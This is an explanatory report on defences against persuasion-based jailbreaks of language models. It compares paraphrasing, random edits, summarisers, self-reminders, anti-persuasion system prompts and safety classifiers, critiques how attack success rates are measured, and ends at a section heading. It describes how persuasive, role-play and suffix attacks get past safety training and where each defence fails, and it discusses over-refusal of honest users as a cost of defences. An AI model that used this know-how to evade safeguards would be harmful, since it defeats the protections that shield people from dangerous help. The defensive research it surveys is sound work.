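# Defences against persuasion-based jailbreaks, and whether they amount to a fundamental fix

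## What persuasion-based jailbreaks are and how defences are scored

A persuasion-based jailbreak is a message or conversation in ordinary language that gets an AI language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The user gives a reason, pleads, claims authority or supplies a false context. This takes no programming or access to the model's internals, and the text can look a lot like what honest people write. Researchers and AI companies have tried many defences, from rewording the user's message to retraining the model, but they still disagree over whether any of them blocks more than the attacks already known.

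A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes an answer by drawing one token, adding it to the text and repeating. Its abilities come from training on a very large amount of writing, some of which covers fraud, malware and explosives. Developers then add safety training, a further round of training on examples and ratings of answers, which makes the model likely to refuse requests for harmful help. Because the model usually draws its tokens partly at random, it may refuse a request on one try and not refuse it on another.

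A jailbreak is an input that gets past a language model's safety training. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to 2007, when owners of the first iPhone began to remove Apple's restrictions from their devices.

In a persuasion-based jailbreak, the user talks to the model as they would to another person and argues for the request. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) distinguish this approach from earlier attacks. Some of those append a string of characters that is meaningless to human readers; the best known, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients to search for the string. Others write the request in, for example, a cipher or a language that safety training barely covered. Role-play attacks invent a fictional scene or give the model a character, so that the forbidden answer becomes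 part of a story.

Persuasion overlaps slightly with other jailbreak categories. A false claim to be a doctor, for example, is both role-play and persuasion. Zeng and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of their own prompts overlapped with fictional scenes and similar methods. Later taxonomies have kept the category. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) gives persuasion its own heading, with sub-groups that range from appeals to logic and authority through urgency to coercion. The term describes the message and does not imply that anything inside the model resembles being convinced.

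### Why fluent text passes the older filters

One early defence looked for improbable wording. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula for a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log Pr(token | the tokens before it) )

If the model assigns every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. Ordinary prose scores low and a run of unrelated fragments scores very high, so the defender picks a threshold and blocks any text that scores above it.

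Perplexity filters work against gibberish. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reports that GCG succeeded less often as its search put more weight on low perplexity, which makes the attack strings read more smoothly. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar result for attacks placed in an email that Gemini retrieves. The filter did extremely well on unreadable strings and poorly on attacks that a person could read.

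Persuasion-based jailbreaks are all readable text. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran a perplexity detector over 3,000 records of fluent jailbreak attempts at five different thresholds. It flagged none of them, although 346 were successful jailbreaks. The detector worked as designed, but persuasive messages are well written and have perplexity similar to that of honest messages, so a threshold low enough to catch them would block honest messages too. Zeng and colleagues left perplexity filters out of their tests of defences for this reason.

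### The study that named the problem

Zeng and colleagues collected 40 persuasion techniques from psychology, sociology, marketing and communication research and grouped them into 15 strategies (the preprint's text gives 13, but its table has 15 rows). The list includes evidence, expert endorsement, flattery, storytelling and time pressure, as well as unethical techniques such as threats, false promises and misrepresentation. They then trained a model, which they have not released, to rewrite a plain harmful request using any of these techniques.

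Their first experiment was a broad test of GPT-3.5, then one of OpenAI's most popular models. It covered 14 categories of forbidden use, with three requests in each. Each request was written in 20 variants for each of the 40 techniques, giving 33,600 prompts. GPT-3.5 blocked the plain versions, but the persuasive versions sometimes succeeded in every category. Logical appeals and appeals to authority succeeded with more than 60% of prompts in certain categories, while threats did comparatively badly. Which technique worked also depended on the request. Logical appeal was strong on unauthorised legal practice and weak on political campaigning, and negative emotional appeal was the reverse, so blocking a few techniques would not be enough.

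The headline figures come from the second experiment, which tested five models on 50 distinct requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. For each request, Zeng and colleagues tried the techniques one at a time, each in a fresh session, until GPT-4, acting as the scorer, classified a response as a jailbreak. One pass through all 40 techniques counted as a trial, and they allowed up to ten trials, so they recorded a failure only after 400 persuasive prompts. Within ten trials, the attack succeeded on 92% of requests for Llama 2 (Meta's open model, in its 7-billion-parameter chat version), 94% for GPT-3.5 and 92% for GPT-4.

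The table below compares persuasion with other attacks at three trials. In PAIR, one of these attacks, a second model keeps revising the prompt in response to the target's answers.

| Share of 50 requests with a successful attack | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, 3 trials | 68% | 86% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR, 3 rounds | 30% | 42% | 54% | 4% | 4% |
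| GCG, 3 trials | 16% | 86% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

These numbers come from five models that date from 2023 and are now several generations old. Zeng and colleagues also told Meta and OpenAI about their findings, so the particular prompts may have stopped working long ago. They note that the design was narrow, since each attack was a single message using a single technique, whereas human persuasion often works by small steps over a conversation and mixes its methods. They also left open how much real harm the answers could do, since some of the same information can be found with a web search. The study's lasting contribution was to show that an attack could be readable, need few resources and work better than the optimised strings that defenders had been preparing for.

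### What a success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt, within a stated number of tries, gets a harmful answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is misleading because it suggests the share of attempts that succeed. The two shares differ greatly when the attacker gets many tries.

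Suppose each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

In the ten-trial experiment, one request could draw at most 400 prompts. With n = 400 and p = 0.5%, the chance that at least one prompt succeeds is about 87%, even though the model refuses 199 prompts out of 200.

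Real attempts are not independent, and some requests are harder than others. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) models repeated attacks by giving each request its own barrier, because no single p fits them all. The GPT-4 results above also show this variation. Persuasion succeeded on 88% of requests within three trials, or 120 prompts. If every request had the same p, it would have been about 1.8%, and ten trials would have succeeded on 99.9% of requests, but they succeeded on only 92%. On a set of 50, the extra 280 prompts per request raised the number of successes from 44 to 46. The formula is useful as a warning about large n, but it predicts particular results poorly.

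Differences in the number of attempts especially distort comparisons between attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which Generation Exploitation scored 89% and GCG 31% on the same model, but Generation Exploitation had 392 sampled answers per request and GCG had one. A method with a 1% chance of success per answer would reach a 98% success rate with 392 answers, so the gap is weak evidence about which method is better. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) reversed a ranking by changing the number and arrangement of attempts. One attack had led another by 32 percentage points, but it trailed by 50 when both had at most five candidate answers.

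Some of the success reported for persuasion may therefore come from repeated asking and would have occurred without persuasion. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain AdvBench requests to Llama 2. With one answer each, none succeeded. With 100 answers each, at the default randomness setting of a common software package, half the requests got at least one answer that their strictest scorer in that experiment classified as harmful. Their informal reading put the figure near 42%. A result from 400 persuasive prompts should thus be compared with one from 400 plain prompts. On this point, the wide scan of GPT-3.5 is better evidence than the well-known 92% figure, because it measures the share of prompts that worked, which does not rise just because the attacker keeps trying.

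Scoring also requires a judge, the model or person that decides which answers are harmful, and judges differ a great deal. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as harmful, which is a strict standard. Nguyen and colleagues tried persuasive prompts on three small open models and scored the answers in three ways. The average success rate was 62% when they checked for the absence of stock refusal phrases, 52.7% when a language model followed written instructions to look for specific and convincing help, and 6.7% when they used a classifier trained on human preferences. They had no independent labels to check which method was right, but the phrase check has a plain weakness. It also gave a 96% success rate for attacks in rare languages, where the model had often just translated the request back into English.

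Judge errors distort the rate in a predictable way. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that for single attempts the expected measured rate is

(share of harmful answers the judge catches) × α + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

A judge that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones turns a true attack success rate of 50% into a measured rate of 60%. Repeated tries make false alarms worse. If the judge's false-alarm rate replaces p in the repeated-tries formula, a judge that wrongly flags one refusal in 200 would report success on about 87% of requests after 400 tries each, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

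Low success rates need the same suspicion. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a test of persuasion on open models in Indian languages, found lower success rates in some of those languages, but attributes this largely to the models' weak command of the language rather than better safety. The zeros for Claude 1 and 2 look more solid, because each stands for 50 requests with up to 120 prompts apiece. However, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a 1% failure rate with at most a 5% chance of error takes 299 clean results. By the same arithmetic, 50 clean results leave room for a failure rate of nearly 6% on similar requests. The zeros also cover only one kind of attack, and Zeng and colleagues note that elaborate fictional scenes still worked on Claude models.

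### Fixed tests, live attackers and the price of refusing

Researchers score a defence in one of two ways. A static test uses a fixed set of attack prompts written without knowledge of the defence. An adaptive test uses an attacker who knows the defence, or probes it, and changes approach in response. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that only adaptive tests give much evidence of robustness. They borrow this standard from computer security, where testers assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, so that a good result reflects a strong defence rather than a weak attack.

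The two tests are likely to give very different results for persuasion, because the same argument can be phrased in many ways and a person who is refused can try another argument. A high attack success rate in a static test shows that a defence fails, but a low rate shows only that a particular set of prompts no longer works. Zeng and colleagues used static tests for the defences they tried, with prompts from their own earlier experiment.

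Defences can make a model less useful to ordinary users. A program that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but helps nobody. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Persuasion makes this hard to avoid, since nurses, novelists and security engineers really do explain who they are and why they ask. A defence can also worsen the answers the model does give. One defence that Zeng and colleagues tried cut GPT-4's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general helpfulness, from 8.97 to 6.65. Assessing a defence therefore requires the attack success rate together with the number of tries, the judge, the kind of attacker and the effect on ordinary users.

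### What would make a fix fundamental

Zeng and colleagues called for "more fundamental solutions" but were a little vague about what these would be. They complained that existing defences were ad hoc and often assumed that attacks would be gibberish, with little attention to what a message means. In the preprint, they add that their defences against persuasion also reduced the success of GCG and PAIR. They took this as a hint that all jailbreaks may be forms of persuasion, and that even a meaningless suffix may be a persuasive message that only the model can read. If so, a fundamental defence would make the model resist persuasion itself. They considered removing persuasive writing from the training data, but thought this would probably make models less useful because persuasion is everywhere in human communication.

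The success of the same defences against both persuasion and meaningless suffixes is weaker evidence of a shared cause than it seems. One of the defences reduced each message to its core request before the model answered, which would discard a meaningless suffix whether or not the suffix worked by persuasion. The call for a more fundamental fix doesn't depend on the attacks sharing a cause, but it needs a more precise criterion for what counts as fundamental.

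In this report, a defence counts as a fundamental fix if it changes what a model knows, how it decides or who can reach a capability, and if it would also work against persuasive prompts that nobody has written yet. A model that never learned how to make a toxin cannot explain it, however persuasive the prompt. A model whose decisions do not depend on claims it cannot check would give the same answer whether a user's plea was true or false. If a laboratory has to prove its identity outside the conversation before it can use a capability, a persuasive prompt cannot unlock that capability.

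The second half of the criterion, that a defence must hold against arguments that do not exist yet, is the more demanding. Safety training changes how a model decides, but it may teach the model to decline only the kinds of appeal that appeared in training, in which case it fails. A filter that catches every known technique also fails, though it may be well worth having. Trials can rule a defence out, but no finite set of them can prove that it would hold against future arguments. The most informative trials use attackers who know how the defence works and are free to invent new approaches.

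## The case for rewriting the prompt or reminding the model

Prompt-level defences change the text given to a language model and leave the model itself unchanged. Some rewrite the user's message before it reaches the model. Others leave the message intact and add a few protective sentences around it.

Part of the appeal of these defences is that they don't require retraining the model. Retraining takes data, computing power and access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and outsiders can't access the weights of a closed model such as GPT-4. But a company that builds a shopping assistant on GPT-4 controls the text it sends to the model, so it can put a reminder in front of every message and remove it the next day if customers complain. A reminder adds a few dozen tokens to each message, and a rewrite takes one extra call to a language model, which can be smaller and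 cheaper than the model that answers.

These defences can also make use of the model's existing safety training. GPT-3.5 had already learned to refuse the plain requests that Zeng and colleagues sent it, but persuasive framing sometimes stopped it from refusing. If a defence removes the framing, or gets the model to discount it, the model is back in a situation its training covered, so the defender doesn't have to teach it anything new about harm. In principle, the defender doesn't have to recognise the persuasion technique either, because a flattering message and a threatening one can contain the same request.

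This argument has a limit that a little algebra makes clear. Suppose a rewriting step fails to remove the framing from a share m of persuasive messages. If those messages succeed with probability a, and the bare request succeeds with probability b, then a single attempt succeeds with probability

m · a + (1 − m) · b

Better rewriting lowers m but doesn't change b. Even a perfect rewrite leaves a plain request, which the model may still answer. Prompt-level defences therefore rely on the model's earlier training to refuse such requests.

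### What each defence does to a message

A user might want a stranger's home address. The model would refuse a plain request, so the user pleads for it, saying that they fell out years ago, that the user badly wants to apologise, and that time is short. Each defence below treats this message differently.

In **paraphrasing**, the defender has a second model reword the message, and the main model sees only the new wording. Zeng and colleagues used ChatGPT for the rewording. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* introduced the idea, mainly to counter the meaningless strings that GCG produces. A paraphrase tends to destroy such a string because the string has no meaning to preserve. But a faithful paraphrase of the plea would still say that the writer regrets an old quarrel, hopes to make amends soon and would like to know where the woman lives. Paraphrasing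 can therefore protect against the plea only through side effects, such as weakening the plea or making the request blunter.

Retokenising splits words into unusual tokens without changing their letters. A common word such as "address" is usually a single token, but a retokeniser might split it into "add" and "ress". This disrupts an attack that depends on exact tokens, but it disrupts a persuasive plea much less, because a model that copes well with typing errors can still work out what the message means.

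In defences based on **random edits**, the defender makes several damaged copies of the message, runs the model on each and compares the answers. If the copies draw refusals, the defender treats the original as an attack. One method deletes tokens at random. Zeng and colleagues set it to drop each token with a probability of 30% and to take 20 samples. Three others, from a defence called SmoothLLM, insert random characters, swap characters or overwrite a continuous patch. For these, Zeng and colleagues made ten copies, changed up to 20% of the text and searched the answers for stock refusal phrases.

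The method makes sense for brittle attacks. If a string works only when 20 particular characters are intact, and each has a 20% chance of changing, it survives with probability 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1%. Most damaged copies then contain a harmful request and some meaningless characters, and the model refuses. The plea for the address has no such critical characters. A reader or a good model can still follow it with a fifth of the letters wrong, so the damaged copies get the same answer as the original and the comparison doesn't detect the attack.

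Another model can summarise a message to its core request, so that the main model receives only the summary. If a user asks for a woman's home address and adds a story about a quarrel, regret and a shortage of time, the main model sees only the request for the address. Zeng and colleagues built two versions. The untuned summariser was GPT-4 with a short instruction to state the core question. The tuned summariser was GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on persuasive messages paired with the plain requests behind them.

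Xie and colleagues introduced self-reminders in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. According to Takemoto's *All in How You Ask for It* (2024), the technique borrows from the psychology of people who remind themselves how they mean to behave. The defender puts an instruction before the user's message, telling the model to answer responsibly and produce nothing harmful or misleading, and repeats the point after it. The persuasive request still reaches the model unchanged, but the model reads the second reminder just before answering. Takemoto credits the technique with strong results against handwritten jailbreak templates, but found that requests fluently reworded by a language model could evade it.

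**A system prompt that resists persuasion.** A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the conversation. Zeng and colleagues wrote a one-sentence version telling the model that it is a helpful assistant, that it is "not easily persuaded" and that it knows right from wrong. Like a self-reminder, this leaves the plea in place. It names persuasion as the thing to resist, which the general wording above does not, but it doesn't mention addresses, privacy or any other kind of harm.

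### How the defences did against persuasive prompts

Zeng and colleagues tested the defences on the persuasive prompts from their ten-trial experiment. They left out the Claude models, which had already resisted those prompts. The table shows the attack success rate on the 50 AdvBench requests and, where reported, GPT-4's usefulness score on MT-Bench.

| Defence | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | GPT-4 on MT-Bench (out of 10) |
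|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Random insertions | 86% | 88% | 92% | not reported |
| Random patches | 84% | 86% | 92% | not reported |
| Random swaps | 80% | 76% | 92% | not reported |
| Random deletions | 80% | 84% | 82% | not reported |
| Retokenising | 76% | 62% | 24% | 8.75 |
| Paraphrasing | 60% | 58% | 34% | 7.99 |
| Untuned summariser | 46% | 42% | 22% | 6.51 |
| System prompt against persuasion | 38% | 12% | 30% | 8.85 |
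| Tuned summariser | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

Each request counts for two percentage points, so small gaps mean little. The random-edit methods range from 80% to 86% on GPT-4, a difference of three requests, and the system prompt beats the untuned summariser there by four. It is harder to put down to chance that random edits barely helped overall, and that three of the four methods didn't lower the attack success rate on Llama 2 at all. They also take the most computation, since the model has to process ten or twenty copies of every message.

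Zeng and colleagues also tried RAIN, a method in which the model checks whether its own answer is harmful. With RAIN, the attack success rate was still 88% on GPT-4, 70% on GPT-3.5 and 60% on Llama 2. Because RAIN evaluates the answer and doesn't change the prompt, it is closer to a classifier than to the other defences here. Zeng and colleagues suggest that it did badly partly because the check had no policy or scoring guide.

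The ranking of the defences depends on the model. Retokenising was the weakest defence on GPT-4 apart from the random edits, but on Llama 2 it did better than both paraphrasing and the system prompt. Zeng and colleagues say this is probably because the GPT models understand altered text better than Llama 2 does. If so, Llama 2 may have seemed safer in some cases only because it didn't understand the request. Their scorer counted only answers with the highest harm rating as successful attacks, so a muddled reply to a broken-up message would count as a successful defence. Of the three models in the table, they measured usefulness only on GPT-4, where retokenising lowered the score by 0.22 points, so we don't know how much it reduced a weaker model's usefulness.

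They also concluded that defences work less well on more advanced models. This holds for retokenising and paraphrasing, but the system prompt worked best on GPT-3.5, the second most advanced of the three models. The table covers only those three models, from two companies, so it is weak evidence of a general trend.

The system prompt seems to offer the best balance of safety and usefulness. One sentence cut GPT-4's attack success rate by 54 points and its MT-Bench score by only 0.12. On GPT-3.5, the number of requests with a successful attack fell from 47 to 6. Zeng and colleagues recommend it over the tuned summariser for GPT-3.5 because of this balance, although the usefulness scores in their table come from GPT-4. In the one example they print, GPT-4 responded to the system prompt with a safer answer rather than its stock refusal.

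MT-Bench doesn't measure over-refusal, so a model could score well on it and still refuse people who give honest reasons for asking sensitive questions. An instruction to resist persuasion seems especially likely to cause such refusals. The score of 8.85 shows that the prompt did little harm to performance on ordinary tasks, but it is weak evidence about over-refusal.

The summarisers made the models worse even at ordinary tasks. Both lowered GPT-4's score by more than two points, and the tuned one lowered Claude 1's from 8.31 to 6.04 and Claude 2's from 8.10 to 6.03. Since the untuned summariser did as much harm as the tuned one, the loss probably comes from summarising itself. If a user pastes in a letter and asks for a gentler second paragraph, a summary that mentions only a request for help with a letter leaves the model with nothing to edit.

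### How much the 2% result is worth

The tuned summariser has by far the best figures in the table. On GPT-4 it let through one request out of 50, compared with 23 for the untuned version. This strongly supports the idea that removing the framing restores the model's refusals. How well the defence would work against other attacks depends on how the summariser learned to remove the framing.

Zeng and colleagues built their attack and their summariser from the same material. For the attack, they trained a rewriting model on 230 persuasive prompts that had already worked on GPT-3.5. For the summariser, they picked 50 of those prompts at random and paired each with the plain request behind it. They added 50 harmless instructions so that the summariser would not learn to find a harmful request in everything. They then tested it on the rewriting model's output, so the test in effect covered only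 the kind of rewriting it had been trained to undo. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the set-up as one where the defender knows what kind of persuasive prompts to expect.

The AdvBench requests, however, came from a different collection, so the summariser could not simply have memorised the answers. The tuned summariser also worked on attacks that looked nothing like its training examples, limiting GCG's success rate to at most 8% on any of the three models and PAIR's to at most 6%. Zeng and colleagues also tested fictional scenes and role-play, which the Claude models handled less well than persuasion. Of almost 27,000 prompts built from handwritten templates and two automated methods, 1,269 succeeded on Claude 2 and 69 on Claude 1. None succeeded on either model after the summariser had processed them.

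So the summariser had learned something broader than one program's habits. But a forbidden question inside a long fictional scene is easy to extract because it usually stands out from the story. Persuasion can be harder to remove. For example, a message may present its request as research into preventing the harm it asks about, which makes it unclear whether the research is part of the question. The untuned summariser apparently got this wrong quite often, even though it was the more capable model, GPT-4. Training on 50 persuasive examples closed nearly all of the gap, but the experiment doesn't show whether the summariser learned to strip justifications in general or only the kinds in those examples. Training on some persuasion techniques and attacking with others would help to distinguish the two.

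No attacker adapted to the summariser either, because the prompts came from an experiment on undefended models. The summariser is itself a language model that reads the attacker's text, so an attacker could try to persuade it too. It also works on one message at a time, so if a user spreads a harmful request over a long conversation, each summary may be accurate and harmless.

The test was also small. By the arithmetic that Kaur applies to clean results, one success in 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 9% on similar requests. The Llama 2 figure is puzzling too. A perfect summariser would turn 400 persuasive prompts into 400 plain ones, and Nguyen and colleagues found that about half of plain requests got at least one harmful answer when they drew 100 answers to each from Llama 2. Yet the tuned summariser's rate on Llama 2, over a nominal ten trials, was 2%. Different judges, sampling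 settings or system prompts may explain the difference. Still, b in the formula above is probably not zero, so a patient attacker would benefit however good the summary was.

### Using the summary to judge the message

Much of the loss of usefulness comes from making the main model answer the summary. A defender can avoid this by using the summary only to decide whether the message is safe and, if it is, passing on the original. Rahman and Harris (2025) built such a defence in *Summary the Savior*, with three steps before the main model receives anything.

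First, a small model (Llama 2 with further training) lists harmful keywords in the message. A second small model then writes a summary around those keywords and assesses, with reasons, whether the message seems improper. Rahman and Harris added the keywords because an ordinary summary tends to blur the details, which can hide a harmful request behind a pleasant description. Finally, a simple statistical classifier sorts the summary into one of three groups. The system blocks messages in the harmful group, lets harmless ones through, and sends those in the third group, which they call "ambiguous harmful", to the main model with a caution attached. In the example of the address, the summary would mention both the wish to apologise and the request for private information, and the message might well end up in the third group.

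Rahman and Harris tested the system on Vicuna (an open model with fairly light safety training), Llama 2 and GPT-4. They used four attacks from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, with 100 prompts per attack. With the system in place, the attack success rate was 0% in every case except PAIR on Vicuna, where it fell from 69% to 22%. The success rate of a random-search attack on GPT-4 fell from 78% to 0%.

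The one exception involved PAIR, whose fluent messages often landed in the ambiguous group. When the system passed these on with a caution, GPT-4 and Llama 2 gave no harmful answers, but Vicuna still answered 29% of them harmfully. Rahman and Harris attribute this to Vicuna's lack of training in following such cautions. The caution is a kind of self-reminder, and it worked only on models that had already learned to refuse.

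The third group also seems to solve part of the over-refusal problem. On 200 mostly harmless but sometimes sensitive prompts, Vicuna refused 3% and Llama 2 refused 7%, with or without the defence. Blocking every ambiguous message would have raised these rates to 9% and 12%.

The zeros are less impressive for other reasons too. Rahman and Harris scored the undefended models with one judge (Llama 3 70B) and the defended models with another (Llama Guard), so part of each drop may come from the change of judge. The attacks came from JailbreakBench, which was also one source of their training data. The classifier was about 95% accurate on summaries and at best roughly 80% accurate on raw prompts, but the model that wrote the summaries had been trained to include a verdict. Another model, Llama 3.1, had produced both the labels and the example summaries, so the 95% largely measures agreement with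 Llama 3.1. The results make a good case for judging a summary and answering the original prompt, but persuasion remains mostly untested. Rahman and Harris did not try the persuasive prompts of Zeng and colleagues, and no attacker adapted to the system.

### What later tests of reminders found

Reminders require the fewest resources of these defences, and their measured benefit varies widely. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks and defences across nine models with 160 forbidden questions. A self-reminder cut the average success rate by 3 to 9 percentage points, depending on the attack. The rate fell from 64% to 57% for PAIR and from 65% to 59% for TAP, both of which use a model to keep revising a readable prompt.

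Some of this weakness may come from the questions, because even without an attack, the nine models gave forbidden answers to 42% of them on average. The rate was 3% for illegal activities but 86% for political activities and 94% for questions about disclosing the use of AI. Company policies ban the last two kinds of content, but the models had evidently not learned to treat them as harmful. In these cases the b term in the formula is large, and a reminder to be responsible can't do much because the model usually wouldn't refuse even without an attack.

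Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, got much better results from reminders. They compared two kinds on small open models. A role reminder tells the model that it is a safe and harmless assistant, while a task reminder tells it to give safe answers and refuse harmful requests. They combined each of AdvBench's 520 requests with six well-known jailbreak templates, which made 3,120 prompts. On Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the share of prompts that succeeded fell from 24.4% to 1.2% with the role reminder and to 6.9% with the task reminder. On Llama 2, it fell from 13.5% to 4.5% and 7.3% respectively.

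These were fixed templates, mostly involving evil characters and orders not to refuse, and most of the models already refused the requests when asked plainly. Those conditions are close to ideal for a reminder. Persuasive messages argue that a responsible assistant would help, rather than asking the model to stop being one. Someone who pleads for an address in order to apologise is appealing to the same good character as the reminder, so the reminder conflicts less with the message.

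Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, tested a fixed safety prompt on two small open models and the more recent Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Their four attacks hid the harmful request in nested fiction, code or scrambled text. In eleven of the twelve combinations of model and attack, the prompt lowered the attack's success rate by less than six percentage points. On Gemini, the success rate of nested fiction fell from 25.7% to 21.3%. The prompt also did little harm, changing scores on tests of knowledge and arithmetic by at most 2.4 points.

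Hu and Hooi got better results with reminders that change over time. In one version, the model reviews its past answers and adds notes about attack patterns to later prompts. They call this a self-reminder, though it differs from the fixed text of Xie and colleagues. On Gemini, it cut the success rate of nested-fiction attacks to 4.5%, but the rate for one code-based attack rose from 5.1% to 8.0%. Hu and Hooi's own system writes a rule after each successful attack, describing the disguise it used, such as one character nested inside another. A separate step then decides whether a new message matches a rule and how firmly to refuse. With this system, no attack succeeded more than 3.5% of the time, but it needed about three times as many model calls. When they removed the step that turned the rules into firm orders and inserted the rules only as reminders, the models often went back to answering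 the attacks.

This approach may not work as well against persuasion. Hu and Hooi tested one family of attacks at a time, so a rule written after the first few attacks succeeded covered nearly everything that followed. Nested stories keep a recognisable structure when the topic changes, but honest-sounding reasons have no distinctive structure for a rule to describe. A rule against users who explain why they are asking would catch many ordinary people.

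Reminders can also fail for reasons unrelated to the attacker. Developers often include demonstrations in a system prompt, which are sample questions with good answers. Wang and colleagues added three of these to each kind of reminder, using either harmless questions or refusals of harmful ones. On AdvBench, the share of safe answers rose by up to 4.5 percentage points with a role reminder but fell by up to 21.2 points with a task reminder. The largest drop was in Qwen-7B-Chat, where three harmless examples lowered the share from 96.5% to 75.3%, which is below the 79.0% it had with no reminder and no examples.

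Their explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs each earlier token when it produces the next one. Every token i gets a score sᵢ, and the share of attention that falls on an instruction is

Σ exp(sᵢ) over the instruction ÷ Σ exp(sᵢ) over all tokens

Extra examples add terms only to the bottom of this fraction, so the instruction's share falls. Wang and colleagues argue that a role reminder avoids this dilution because good examples reinforce the role. This is plausible but incomplete, because the role reminder and the task reminder sit in the same place in the prompt, and the formula predicts dilution for both. The measured benefit is also fragile. Averaged over four test sets, adding examples slightly lowered the share of safe answers even with role reminders, by 0.6 points for harmless examples and 0.9 for refusals. With task reminders the average losses were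 3 and 4 points, and the results varied widely between models.

The attacker's message and the reminder sit in the same context and compete to influence the model's response. Automated search can find stronger protective wording than people write by hand, but only tests against attackers who adapt to that wording can show how well it works. The attacker also has the advantage of length, because a protective prompt must be short and general enough to precede every conversation, while a persuasive message can be as long as its author likes and address one request in detail.

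## The case for classifiers around the model

A classifier safeguard is a separate model, or a small probe on the main model's internal states, that labels text as harmful or harmless and can block an answer. Unlike a reminder, it doesn't have to compete with the attacker's message. It also doesn't reply to the user, so nobody can argue with it in the ordinary way.

Suppose a user claims to be a toxicologist and persuades a model to explain how to produce a nerve agent. Even if defenders have never seen that claim before, the answer is still a list of production steps. A filter that checks only the answer isn't exposed to the claim, so it doesn't matter how persuasive the claim is. If this works, the filter would meet the harder half of the test for a fundamental fix, because it would also work against new arguments.

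An attacker has to get past both the model and the classifiers in the same conversation, because the classifiers are separate and overcoming the model's refusals doesn't disable them. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic (the company behind the Claude models) made this argument after a researcher shared apparent jailbreaks of its model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic added that some of the examples hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. This is a company's account of its own product, but the argument for separate classifiers doesn't depend on it.

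People who defend this approach accept that some harmful answers may get through. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aim to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a subject. A novice who wants to make a weapon needs detailed answers to many questions and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so an occasional success isn't much use. If a process has ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer on each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The 60% comes from the most successful attacker in the paper's tests. The paper describes the calculation as illustrative because real steps aren't independent or equally hard, and a partial answer can still help.

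They also expect people to keep finding weaknesses, which they hope to handle with monitoring and quick patches. So the aim is to make universal jailbreaks rare, hard to find and short-lived.

### How a filter learns what to block

Meta's *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) was an early and influential filter, made by training the smallest Llama 2 model to label conversations. It receives a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, and its first output token is either "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of that token serves as a score, so a developer can choose how cautious to make the filter.

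Llama Guard checks the user's messages and the model's answers as separate tasks. A harmless question about how to buy a tiger could still get a harmful answer, such as a recommendation to steal one from a zoo. Inan and colleagues defined six categories of harm: violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, controlled substances, self-harm and criminal planning. During training they sometimes removed a category from the list and relabelled the matching examples as safe, so that Llama Guard would learn to judge by whatever list it received.

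The training data came from 13,997 prompts and answers that Meta's red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) labelled by hand. About half the prompts were safe. Of the rest, 3,915 concerned criminal planning, but only 166 concerned weapons and 89 concerned self-harm. Hand-labelling gives a filter few examples of rare subjects, including some of the most dangerous ones.

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic got round this with written rules, which they call a constitution. It lists permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as ways to purify restricted chemicals. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes questions in every category and then answers them. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them using known jailbreak techniques, and a model writes further attacks, some several turns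 long. Sharma and colleagues then add harmless conversations and train the classifiers on all of it. The permitted list matters as much as the forbidden one because it teaches the classifiers to let ordinary chemistry through. To cover a new threat, they change the rules and generate new data.

Their system has an input classifier, which reads what the user sends, and an output classifier, which scores the answer as the model writes it. At each token, the output classifier estimates how likely it is that the complete answer will be harmful. For the last quarter of training, its estimate at token t was the highest score so far:

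score at t = max of σ(z₁), σ(z₂), …, σ(zₜ)

Here zₜ is the classifier's raw output at token t, and σ converts it into a probability. Taking the maximum makes sense because the system stops the answer as soon as one score passes the threshold, and it can't take back what the user has already read.

### What the first red-teaming programme found

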